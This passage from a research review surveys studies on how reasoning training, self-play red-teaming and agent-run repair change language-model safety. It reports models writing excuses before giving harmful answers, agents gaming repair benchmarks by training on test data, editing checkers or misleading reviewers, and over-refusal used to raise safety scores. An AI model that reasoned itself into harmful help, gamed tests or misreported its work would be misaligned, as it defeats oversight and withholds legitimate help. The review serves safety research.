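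A model may need to justify a harmful answer only if it still has a rule against giving it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers deliberately rewarded misbehaviour, so the experiment is very different from harmless reasoning training. For 92% of their harmful answers, models with earlier training in a particular character first argued that their rule didn't apply. gpt-oss-20b did so for 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification at all.

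### Compliance and perceived harm inside the network

To find out what the excuses do, Yong and Bach examined activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes text. They gave the original Qwen model 100 questions that sound dangerous but may be harmless, both with instructions to help with everything and with instructions to refuse. Comparing the activations gave a direction in the network that corresponds to compliance. They then used instructions to classify every request as harmful or every request as harmless, which gave a direction for perceived harm. The two directions were almost at right angles, so they appear to measure different things.

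The score at layer l is

⟨h_l, v_l⟩ / ‖V‖

where h_l is the model's activation at that layer, v_l is the direction there, and V joins the directions from all layers. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when the activation points strongly along the direction.

Yong and Bach applied these measures mainly to s1.1-7B, a Qwen model trained on 1,000 reasoning examples. After the model read a harmful request, but before it began reasoning, its compliance score was already strongly positive, while the original Qwen model's was strongly negative. So the training had made the model more inclined to comply even before it could produce an excuse for doing so.

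They then tested the effect of the excuses in 102 cases. Whenever the model wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence, they had it write a different sentence at that point, keeping the earlier reasoning the same. The self-jailbreaking sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 ± 0.8 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9 ± 0.4. The replacement sentences had almost no effect, with changes of −0.2 ± 0.7 and 0.1 ± 0.5.

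This is good evidence that the excuses shift the model's internal state. It's weaker evidence that the shift causes the harmful answer, because a sentence proposing an innocent purpose would make a request look less harmful anyway. To test whether the shift is the cause, Yong and Bach added the perceived-harm direction back into the activations after an excuse. The model refused more often as they added more of it. Adding this direction might cause refusals for any request, so the same intervention on harmless requests would be a useful control.

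These findings concern better reasoning more than self-repair. At least six of the nine models learned wholly or partly by imitating reasoning supplied to them, much of it from other models such as DeepSeek-R1. Two others, Nemotron and UniReason, learned from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, but Nemotron started from a model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1. UniReason is therefore the closest to self-repair, although its developers supplied the mathematics problems.

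### Fifty safety examples

The same study includes a remedy that needs little extra data. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model on the same 1,000 problems, plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests. The attack success rate was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without the extra examples, and the model's scores in mathematics and science stayed about the same. In a similar experiment with a Llama model, the rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

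The retrained Qwen model still wrote excuses for complying in about 37% of the cases where it gave a safe answer, but it refused anyway. Its compliance score had fallen, which fits the finding that readiness to comply comes before the excuse. Protection was weaker against disguised requests from the WildJailbreak collection, which succeeded 19.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. The study didn't report whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

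Shao and colleagues used more safety examples than the Qwen experiment but got a much smaller improvement. After the general 7B Absolute Zero model's self-training, they trained it on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-training. With 400 requests, these three figures are too close to tell whether the added training had no effect or fully reversed the decline. The fifty examples in the Qwen experiment may have helped more because they were part of the reasoning training from the start. The Qwen model had also been good at refusing before that training, so the examples may have preserved a habit that was weaker in the Absolute Zero model to begin with.

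### Learning to recover from bad reasoning

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to notice and correct unsafe reasoning. Their method, RECAP, addresses a weakness they had found in several models, which tended to continue whatever reasoning they started from. When they made a 32-billion-parameter model continue from the first 200 words of a much less safe model's reasoning, its share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%.

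In RECAP, half of the safety prompts begin with flawed reasoning from another model, which leads towards complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. The model being trained has to continue from this reasoning, and earns a reward only if its final answer is appropriate. As in the self-grading experiments, an answer becomes more likely if its reward is above average, but here the average covers several attempts at the same prompt. The model is trained only on the text after the planted reasoning, so it doesn't learn to produce the flaw.

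The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same 5,000 training prompts, of which 1,000 were harmful, 1,000 were harmless but easy to refuse by mistake, and 3,000 were mathematics problems.

| Test | Before | Imitation | Ordinary reinforcement | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 73.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
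| The same, after planted unsafe reasoning | 45.1% | 57.5% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised requests | 24.4% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests | 90.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 81.0% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

On plain harmful requests, ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Practice in recovery mattered more when requests were disguised or the reasoning had already gone wrong. It also avoided the over-refusal that the other two methods caused, a common problem when models train against attacks. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, recovery practice produced the same large gain after planted reasoning (98.1%, compared with 80.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning), but no extra gain on plain harmful requests.

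The planted reasoning had to be flawed. When Peng and colleagues planted safe reasoning instead, the model became less safe than with no planted reasoning at all. This may be because the model learns by comparing the rewards of different attempts. If a safe start leads every attempt to a safe answer, the rewards are about equal, and the model has nothing to learn from their differences. Planting flaws in every harmful prompt was also worse than planting them in half, because the model got no practice in starting safely on its own.

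RECAP teaches a form of self-repair, since the model must find and correct a flaw in its reasoning. But other models wrote the flawed reasoning, and the reward came from outside the model, so the result can't show that a model that judged itself would become safer.

### Safety verdicts in the training text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) started earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of ordinary text. They split the text into passages of roughly 100 words and used a small separate classifier to insert a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each one. They ended the text after an unsafe passage to teach the model to stop too. Later training used the same format. The finished model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, inserts these labels into its own answers as it writes them.

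The test most relevant to self-improvement is further training on school mathematics, after which none of the harmful test requests succeeded against the researchers' model. After training on deliberately harmful answers, 7% succeeded, compared with more than 75% for a conventionally trained model. These results were partly due to mixing about 30 of each model's earlier training examples into the new data and prompting the researchers' model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without these two measures, 20.75% of harmful requests succeeded against that model after the mathematics training and 79.5% after the harmful training. Verdicts in pretraining therefore don't protect a model whose new owner can change both its training and its prompts, and even harmless training noticeably weakened its refusals.

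Another model learned to write verdicts only after pretraining. With the same precautions, it also remained safe after the mathematics training, and it was less safe than the model pretrained on verdicts only when the new data was harmful. So putting verdicts in pretraining may add little safety if the developer controls the training and uses harmless tasks.

Li and colleagues also tested whether removing dangerous text would be enough, using a small artificial world where invented compounds cause invented health effects. The only forbidden questions ask how to cause a harmful effect. One model never saw text that answered such questions, but it could work out the answers from descriptions of side effects. After harmless further training, it answered 43.2% of the forbidden questions. A model that saw the same text with verdicts answered 2.2%. A model can evidently acquire a dangerous ability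 from harmless facts, and then needs some tendency to withhold it.

### Why refusals fell in some experiments and rose in others

None of these studies includes the full four-arm comparison, which has unrelated editing and repair by another author as controls. Most compare a model only with an earlier version of itself or with a model trained by another method.

| Experiment | Effect on safety | Did the training promote safe answers? | Who wrote the material? | Most useful missing arm |
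|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Fell | No | The model | The same kind of tasks by another author |
| SE-Agent's memory | Fell | No | The model | Unrelated notes in the same prompt |
| Reasoning training | Fell | No | Mostly others | The same problems with the model's own solutions |
| Fifty safety examples | Rose | Yes | Others | Safety examples by the model itself |
| RECAP | Rose | Yes | The model, continuing others' flawed reasoning | Flaws from the model's own reasoning |
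| Safety verdicts | Rose | Yes | Ordinary text, with a classifier's verdicts | Verdicts by the model itself |

In every row of the table, refusals strengthened when the training promoted safe answers and weakened when it did not. Who wrote the training data does not predict the direction of the change. The best evidence that promoting safe answers is the cause comes from two versions of s1.1-7B, which had the same starting model and the same 1,000 problems and differed only in fifty safety examples. The attack success rate was 80.2% without those examples and 4.9% with them. Ordinary mathematics or programming tasks give a model no practice in refusing, because every task has a solution and the model does well by attempting all of them. If its refusals weaken during training, nothing in those tasks restores them.

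On this account, the training was meant to improve safety among other things, so the rises aren't side effects. They show that a model can get better at reasoning without becoming less safe, but they don't contradict the finding that self-improvement on other tasks can erode refusals.

The change in a model's refusal rate also depends on where it started. A model that already refuses 98% of harmful requests has almost no room to improve, whereas the Llama model in RECAP initially gave safe answers to only 58%. Even a crude method might have raised that figure, as plain imitation did. Comparing the size of a fall in one model with a rise in another is therefore a poor way to judge the methods.

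Training a model on its own writing doesn't have to weaken its refusals. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to refuse disguised harmful requests by using its own refusals of the plain versions. The model corrects an inconsistency in its behaviour and becomes safer. As in the earlier experiments with self-written refusals, the training was meant to improve safety.

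Testing whether it matters who wrote the training solutions would take four training runs from the same starting model. Two runs would use the model's own solutions to a set of math problems, and two would use another model's solutions to the same problems. One run in each pair would also include fifty safety examples. All four should reach about the same math score. If refusals fell to around 70% without the safety examples, a test with 400 harmful requests would measure the difference in refusal rate between those two runs with a standard error of about three percentage points. The test could therefore miss an effect smaller than about six points, and detecting a three-point effect would take about 1,600 requests.

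## Training a model against its own attacks

RECAP trains a model to recover from flaws that other models supply. In self-play red-teaming, the model looks for its own flaws. It writes a message meant to draw out a bad answer, answers that message as it would answer a user, and earns a reward for success in each role. Some versions use two separate models. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new weaknesses, whereas a defender trained on a fixed collection of attacks soon learns little more from them. The repair is meant to make the model harder to manipulate. Over-refusal is an obvious risk, because a model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing everything.

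### Rewards for attacking and defending

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model acts as both attacker and defender, using the same weights. The attacker rewrites a plain request, trying to make a harmful one harder to recognise or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten request. Each reasons privately before writing. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

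The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the defender's with the sign reversed. If each part is worth one point, the main outcomes are:

| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | +2 |
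| Harmful | Safe information, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmless help | +2 | −2 |

A defender that refuses everything loses two points on each harmless request. The attacker earns a further bonus when rewriting leaves a harmful request harmful or a harmless request harmless, so the defender continues to see both kinds.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified game, the defender responds safely to every request at any Nash equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. An unsafe answer earns the defender −1 and a bare refusal earns 0. If the defender answered some request unsafely, the attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender to −1. The defender could then get 0 by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that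 training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. A refusal counts as safe, so the proof doesn't rule out over-refusal either.

### One set of weights or two

Liu and colleagues share the weights partly to save memory and partly so that the model finds its own blind spots rather than those an outside attacker happens to exploit. They compare each output only with others from the same role so that one model can learn from opposite rewards.

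In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue against using the same model as attacker and defender. They reason that a model is unsafe as a defender if the right prompt can make it write harmful attacks, so they train two separate models. They also reject giving the two models exactly opposite rewards, because the attacker can then win by provoking gibberish. Their attacker instead succeeds when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

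They also warn that when the attacker and defender share weights, the attacker may start refusing to attack. In Self-RedTeam, Llama refused about 25% of the requests to write an attack, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training carried over into the attacking role. Self-play may not have caused the refusals, since Paulus and colleagues found that an ordinary Llama model already refuses to write attacks.

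### Robustness and helpfulness after Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues trained four models that already had safety training and one Llama model from which that training had been removed. Of their 12 main tests, nine were on harmful requests, two on harmless requests and one on conversation. The Qwen models improved on all nine harmful-request tests, and the ordinary Llama model improved on eight. The table shows one test of each kind, plus an additional test of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits.

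| Model | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Conversation (win rate) | Checkable instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% | 63.4% → 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% | 74.3% → 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% | 80.4% → 74.3% |
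| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% | 77.3% → 69.3% |
| Llama, safety removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% | – |

Over-refusal changed little in the four aligned models. They answered slightly fewer of the harmless requests in the table but slightly more of those in the other over-refusal test. The stripped model, which had refused almost nothing, now declined nearly a fifth of the harmless requests in the table.

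The Qwen models maintained or improved their win rates in conversation, and Llama's fell slightly. But all four aligned models lost between 6 and 8.5 points on checkable instructions. Writing attacks probably didn't cause this drop, because copies that Liu and colleagues trained only as defenders, against fixed attacks, scored within about a point of the self-play models. The private reasoning is a more likely cause in Qwen, since the three Qwen models lost less than two points when trained by self-play without it, though Llama still lost about seven.

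The same comparison suggests that self-play itself adds a little over-refusal. The aligned self-play models answered 0.5 to 1.9 points fewer of the suspicious-looking harmless requests than the defender-only copies, and the stripped model answered 8.8 points fewer. But disguised attacks also succeeded less often against every self-play model, by 13 points for the largest Qwen.

Helpfulness held up partly because Liu and colleagues mixed about 30,000 examples of ordinary conversation into the training, with answers from the original model. Without them, the largest Qwen's win rate fell to 21.0%, but only 27.2% of disguised attacks succeeded instead of 37.2%. Private reasoning made Llama less likely to refuse the harmless requests that looked suspicious. When neither version had the conversation examples, Llama answered 85.2% of these requests with private reasoning and 52.8% without it.

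LLM-LAT, a rival defence, blocked most attacks on Llama but caused severe over-refusal. On one test, the share of ordinary harmless requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Self-RedTeam avoided that outcome, but attacks spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded on 62% to 80% of the harmful goals tested in the three Qwen models.

### Replaying past failures

A model that trains only on its latest attacks may forget how to resist earlier ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory of failures to self-play in which the attacker and defender share weights. A judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so the two always add up to 1.

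Attacks that the defender handled badly go into one pool, and goals for which the attacker found no effective attack go into another. The priority of item i for replay is

(1 − r̄ᵢ) + c√(ln N / (nᵢ + 1))

where r̄ᵢ is its latest reward, nᵢ is the number of times it has been replayed, N is the number of items in the pool, and c sets the weight given to neglected items. With N = 100 and c = 0.5, an attack with a reward of 0.25 and eight earlier replays has a priority of 1.11. One with a reward of 0.5 and no replays has a priority of 1.57, so it comes first although the defender handles it better. An item leaves the pool once its reward reaches a set threshold.

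The average success rate of six kinds of attack against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 78% to 2.0%. Without replay it fell to 5.1%, so self-play accounted for most of the drop. It was 6.2% when the two roles used separate models, so sharing a model was better for robustness. Replay helped less in Mistral. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the paper reports two different results, 5.1% and 10.1%, for what appears to be the same test of the Vicuna model.

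Abilities declined more clearly than in Self-RedTeam. Wang and colleagues tested three models on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and knowledge, and all 18 scores fell, by between 1.6 and 9.2 points. They describe performance as largely preserved, which is fair only in comparison with other defences, most of which lowered scores more. The training used only harmful goals, so its reward did not discourage refusing harmless requests. On one test, the trained models refused about 25% of the safe requests, a lower rate than under four other defences. But Wang and colleagues give no figure for the models before training, so it is unclear whether self-play raised or lowered the rate.

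### A separate attacker with many opponents

OpenAI's GPT-Red is a separate model that started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied set of defenders. It specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as a web page or an email to divert a model from its task. GPT-Red gets a reward when a valid attack succeeds. A defender gets one for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it gains little by abandoning tasks that look risky.

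*GPT-Red* reports that an attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, one tactic accounted for 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Updating the defender doesn't always prevent this narrowing. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders in alternation, and the attacks still became less varied. A defender trained against a narrow range of attacks can end up resisting little else.

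OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against the new model succeeded in a repeat of scenarios from a public competition. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests on kinds of attacks and settings kept out of training. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with earlier releases, not with a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so other changes may account for part of the improvement. In its announcement of GPT-Red, the company says it tested for over-refusal and found normal abilities unaffected, but it gives no figures.

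### How the wording of refusals affects over-refusal

Over-refusal also depends on what a model learns to say when it refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals of harmful requests. For some copies, the refusals opened with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave a reason, while for others they gave only the reason.

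With the stock sentence, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 71% with reasons alone. Safety fell slightly, as compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test but rose from 2% to 6% on another. Reasons that named the dangerous act worked better than general ones.

The problem seems to be repetition as much as refusal. When every reason followed the words "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless requests. In another test, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model went from answering 88% of harmless questions about shooting, such as how to shoot a good photo, to answering 72%. It had apparently learned to connect the word with the refusal instead of considering what the person wanted.

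These were imitation experiments, and self-play might not have the same effect. The risk is plausible, though, because Self-RedTeam rewards a refusal more than safe information and doesn't reward varied wording. None of the self-play studies reports whether its models converged on a stock refusal. The judge that Paulus and colleagues use rates answers higher when they redirect a harmful request to safe, related information, which may reduce the risk.

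### What a shared judge can miss

When one judge scores both roles, its mistakes affect both. If it fails to recognise a certain kind of harmful advice, the defender earns a full reward for giving that advice and the attacker earns nothing for drawing it out, so neither is rewarded for exposing the problem. Replay wouldn't help, because the pool would record the exchange as a failed attack. If the judge instead mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones, it rewards the defender for refusing them.

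Bullwinkel and colleagues use a fixed rule to stop their defender from escaping a bad score by switching languages. The defender gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin. A rule like this catches only the tricks its designers know about.

Liu and colleagues have good evidence that their gains in robustness don't depend on WildGuard. They trained a copy of Qwen 7B with a different classifier, and it beat the copy trained with WildGuard on eight of 11 safety tests. Attacks scored by other judges also succeeded less often. But these checks cover harmful answers and refusals, not whether the model grades itself fairly or is honest about uncertainty. The closest is a test of common misconceptions, on which scores changed by no more than a point.

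### What the attacking role leaves behind

A model trained to both attack and defend keeps both skills. Attacks written by Wang and colleagues' model succeeded against GPT-4o 59% of the time, about as often as attacks from a model built specifically for attacking. Liu and colleagues recommend filters, restricted access, and a system prompt that tells their models to refuse requests resembling the attack-writing instructions from training. They acknowledge that the system prompt can't guarantee protection.

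Skill at attacking is a by-product of the method. A greater willingness to write attacks for users would be collateral value drift, since the repair needs that willingness only during training. None of these studies reports comparing its models' responses to plainly worded requests for attacks before and after self-play, or testing whether practice at disguising harmful requests makes a model more deceptive towards its users. The greater robustness of shared weights in Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule out greater willingness, because a model can resist other people's attacks and still write its own.

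OpenAI avoids the problem in its public models by keeping GPT-Red separate from them. It also mixed ordinary training tasks into GPT-Red's own training, partly to preserve the attacker's honesty, but it doesn't report how honest GPT-Red would have been without those tasks.

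## Tests of AI agents assigned to repair a model

In self-play, researchers design the training and the model supplies the attacks and answers. An AI agent can also design the training. Researchers give it a flawed model, some tests and a computer, and the agent decides what data and training method to use.

An AI agent's repair of a model can go wrong in two ways. The agent may game the task by raising the scores without fixing the flaw, or it may fix the flaw honestly but change something else about the model, such as how readily it refuses requests. Collateral value drift is a side effect of honest repair, but gaming can add to it because models that learn to exploit tests sometimes misbehave in other situations too.

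### What the agents may change and see

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten known failures, including deception, concealing uncertainty, complying with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, the researchers chose an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that clearly had it.

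Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each round, an agent picked a method, wrote a description of it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. It could use almost any method and any permitted public data, but not test questions or training text written by itself or any larger model. Before each run, another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for violations.

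The agents knew the names of three to five tests of the failure and saw the model's scores on them, but not the questions. A held-out test measured the same failure in a different setting. The agents never saw its results, and file permissions kept them from reading its data. A repair was accepted only if the model also passed three tests of ordinary ability, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following.

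The score for each test was the share of the remaining gap that a repair closed:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a test would have closed half its gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a repair closed 0.5 of the gap on two tests and 0.08 on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.36 and the geometric mean 0.27. If the model failed to improve on even one test, the score was zero.

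The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap. The agent asked Gemma-2-2B plain factual questions, recorded its answers, and trained it to give the same answers under pressure, for example when a user offered a tip for a different answer. Because a model could learn from this to contradict everything, the agent included pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to respond to whether the statement was true. It also added examples of following harmless formatting instructions.

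### Scores on held-out tests

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the tests they could see across the ten failures. The top-ranked method also beat the unrepaired model on the held-out test for every failure. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which leading methods to examine further, so the fairest final check was an open-ended audit that they had not used to make that choice. On the audit's ten-point scale, where lower is safer, susceptibility to injected instructions fell from 8.7 to 2.1 and deception from 7.5 to about 5.7. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

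The agents outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers addressed. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Using several tests was essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one test of prompt injection, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but −11.9% and 2.0% on two tests the team had not seen. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak test had the same problem, with an average change near zero on the others. This can happen without cheating if an agent finds a repair that fits the way one test's prompts are written.

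A held-out test also loses its value if the agent can see how it scored. An earlier project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had Claude Opus 4.6 agents train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The correct answers were hidden, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time. An agent can then change one answer, resubmit, and learn from the score whether the change was right. The researchers stopped the gaming only when they limited submissions to about ten over hundreds of hours of work. When they later tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it improved performance by only half a point, which was within the noise.

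### Claude Sonnet 5 trains Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had gone through some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general capability. It could create training data but not change the training method. It had to address all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse, increased over-refusal, or made the model more likely to notice that it was in a test.

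In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's result is impressive, but the comparison is tilted in its favour, because it was optimising the same audit that produced these scores and 65% was its best attempt. Anthropic's own training also had to prepare the model for much more than these ten failures. Nobody tested whether the repair would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which can weaken refusals.

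### How agents game a repair

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides specification gaming into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score is flawed, so the agent can earn it by valid but undesirable means. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the environment has a loophole. Fixing the first kind requires changing what the score rewards, while fixing the second requires closing the loophole.

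Over-refusal is one way to exploit a flawed score. In the single-test experiments, methods that failed the check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap on one jailbreak test, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In an extreme case, the repaired model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) documented many loopholes. The researchers gave agents ten hours and one processor to improve a small base model's score on one of seven tests. The rules barred agents from training on test data, altering the scoring software or submitting a different model. A language model inspected the agents' code afterwards, and a run that broke the rules received only the base model's original score.

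The agents generally showed that they understood the rules on test data. But in 12 runs on a test of calling software functions, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on test data. This may have been partly a mistake, because the site that hosts the test labels its questions "train", and the agent often failed to recognise them as test questions. In another case, the same agent noted that it must not use an outside model to write training data, but it used one four and a half hours later, after repeated failures. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the agent by then.

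Some violations are harder to excuse. An audit of further runs flagged contaminated training data 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in 84 runs. In one case, it added a suffix to the names of copied test functions but left the problems unchanged. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted a ready-made model.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such loopholes, since Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

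Chen and colleagues found less cheating among their agents. Their monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and no confirmed cheat became a reported method. In 26 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Agents copied a test's format into the training data in ten attempts and tried to mislead the reviewer in eight. Some attempts involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one flagged attempt ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

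The true number could be higher. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of people and research agents working together, tested how well models find cheating in long records of agents' work. The agents in these records could read the automatic checker and sometimes alter it. One agent edited the checker to keep the best of several runs instead of their average. A typical record had 264 commands, one of which was a hack.

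Claude Opus 5 was the best monitor. On average, it found 73% of the hacking commands in a record, and 70% of the commands it flagged were hacks. For Claude Opus 4.8, which confirmed the flagged cases for Chen and colleagues, those figures were 55% and 59%. Their monitor had an easier task, since it only had to notice that an attempt involved cheating, not find the exact commands. Still, these results make it unlikely that a monitor of this kind catches every case of cheating.

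Li and colleagues' 169 records don't indicate how often agents cheat, because all of them contained a hack and the researchers had inserted most of the hacks themselves. They did this partly because their agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Clear rules therefore seem to reduce cheating, but PostTrainBench shows that they don't always prevent it.

### Side effects of honest repairs

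There is much less evidence on what else an honest repair changes. PostTrainBench scored each trained model only on the test whose score the agent was trying to raise, so it could not have detected a model becoming less honest or refusing fewer requests. In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues tested each repaired model for the failure being repaired and for ordinary ability, but not for the other nine failures.

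Even the limited tests of ability showed that instruction-following fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These repairs passed the acceptance gate because it rejected a model only when its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original's, which required a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. This rule is lenient because two scores with equal standard errors must differ by 3.9 standard errors before their intervals stop overlapping, but a difference of 2.8 is already significant at the 5% level. By that standard, a fall of 8 to 9 points would be significant, so the five larger falls are probably real.

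Following instructions less reliably is mainly a loss of ability, not a change in values. The repairs could plausibly cause it, because a model that learns to resist manipulative instructions may also start to ignore legitimate ones.

Two further experiments measured values more directly. Teams of 12 agents spent a week repairing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in larger models, using an audit in which a lower score means a safer model.

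| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Average audit score, start → end | 6.20 → 4.92 | 6.54 → 4.30 |
| Repairs scored | 340 | 227 |
| Improved all ten behaviours | 116 | 141 |
| Gave more help with harmful tasks | 135 | 51 |
| Rejected by a gate | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for over-refusal | 69 | 84 |

When the agents worked on all ten behaviours, help with harmful tasks got worse most often. Most of these changes were small enough to be due to chance, and the check for significant harm to any of the ten behaviours rejected only two repairs of the smaller model and none of the larger one. Over-refusal was a much bigger problem. The highest-scoring repair of GLM-4-32B scored 48.0 but failed the over-refusal check, and the best repair that passed every check scored 21.6. Without the over-refusal check, the agents would have delivered the higher-scoring model, even though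 it refused too many harmless requests.

These experiments show that agents can repair several values together without an obvious trade-off among them. But the repairs also have side effects on whatever the score leaves out, at least when refusing more is an easy way to raise the score. Anthropic acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged other important abilities that nobody measured. The methods could also have damaged values outside the ten, such as political even-handedness.

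### Flaws with no test

Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which automated repair could fail. The most serious is that some flaws have no test, either because they are new or because they were too rare or minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. An agent that works by raising scores then has no score to raise, and a gate can't protect a value it doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict the failures of the next generation, and automatically turning a few examples of a new failure into a full test.

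Another problem is that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. The agents in this study could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. Repairs for the slower failures would improve slowly, perhaps more slowly than the models' abilities. The remaining danger is an agent that pursues reward strongly enough to manipulate the evaluation and hide the manipulation. The agents in this study often revealed their cheating in their written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models may not.

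Agents could in principle write the missing tests themselves, but Li and colleagues found that they still need human help. The researchers asked an agent running Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, to create a difficult test of research skills and revise it over ten rounds. Without human direction, the agent produced a test on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98%. Given a one-sentence description of what to measure, it produced two other tests, on which Opus 5 scored 83% and 91%. Given detailed instructions and chosen source material, it produced tests of the same two subjects on which Opus 5 scored 66% and 84%.

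Only one run had no direction. A hard test isn't necessarily a good one, and a separate review caught faults that could not be seen in the scores, such as answers leaking into files that the test-taker could read. None of these tests concerned values, but a test that almost every model passes would be useless for finding a hidden flaw. Deciding what to look for is even harder when nobody has described the flaw.

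### Repairing another model and repairing oneself

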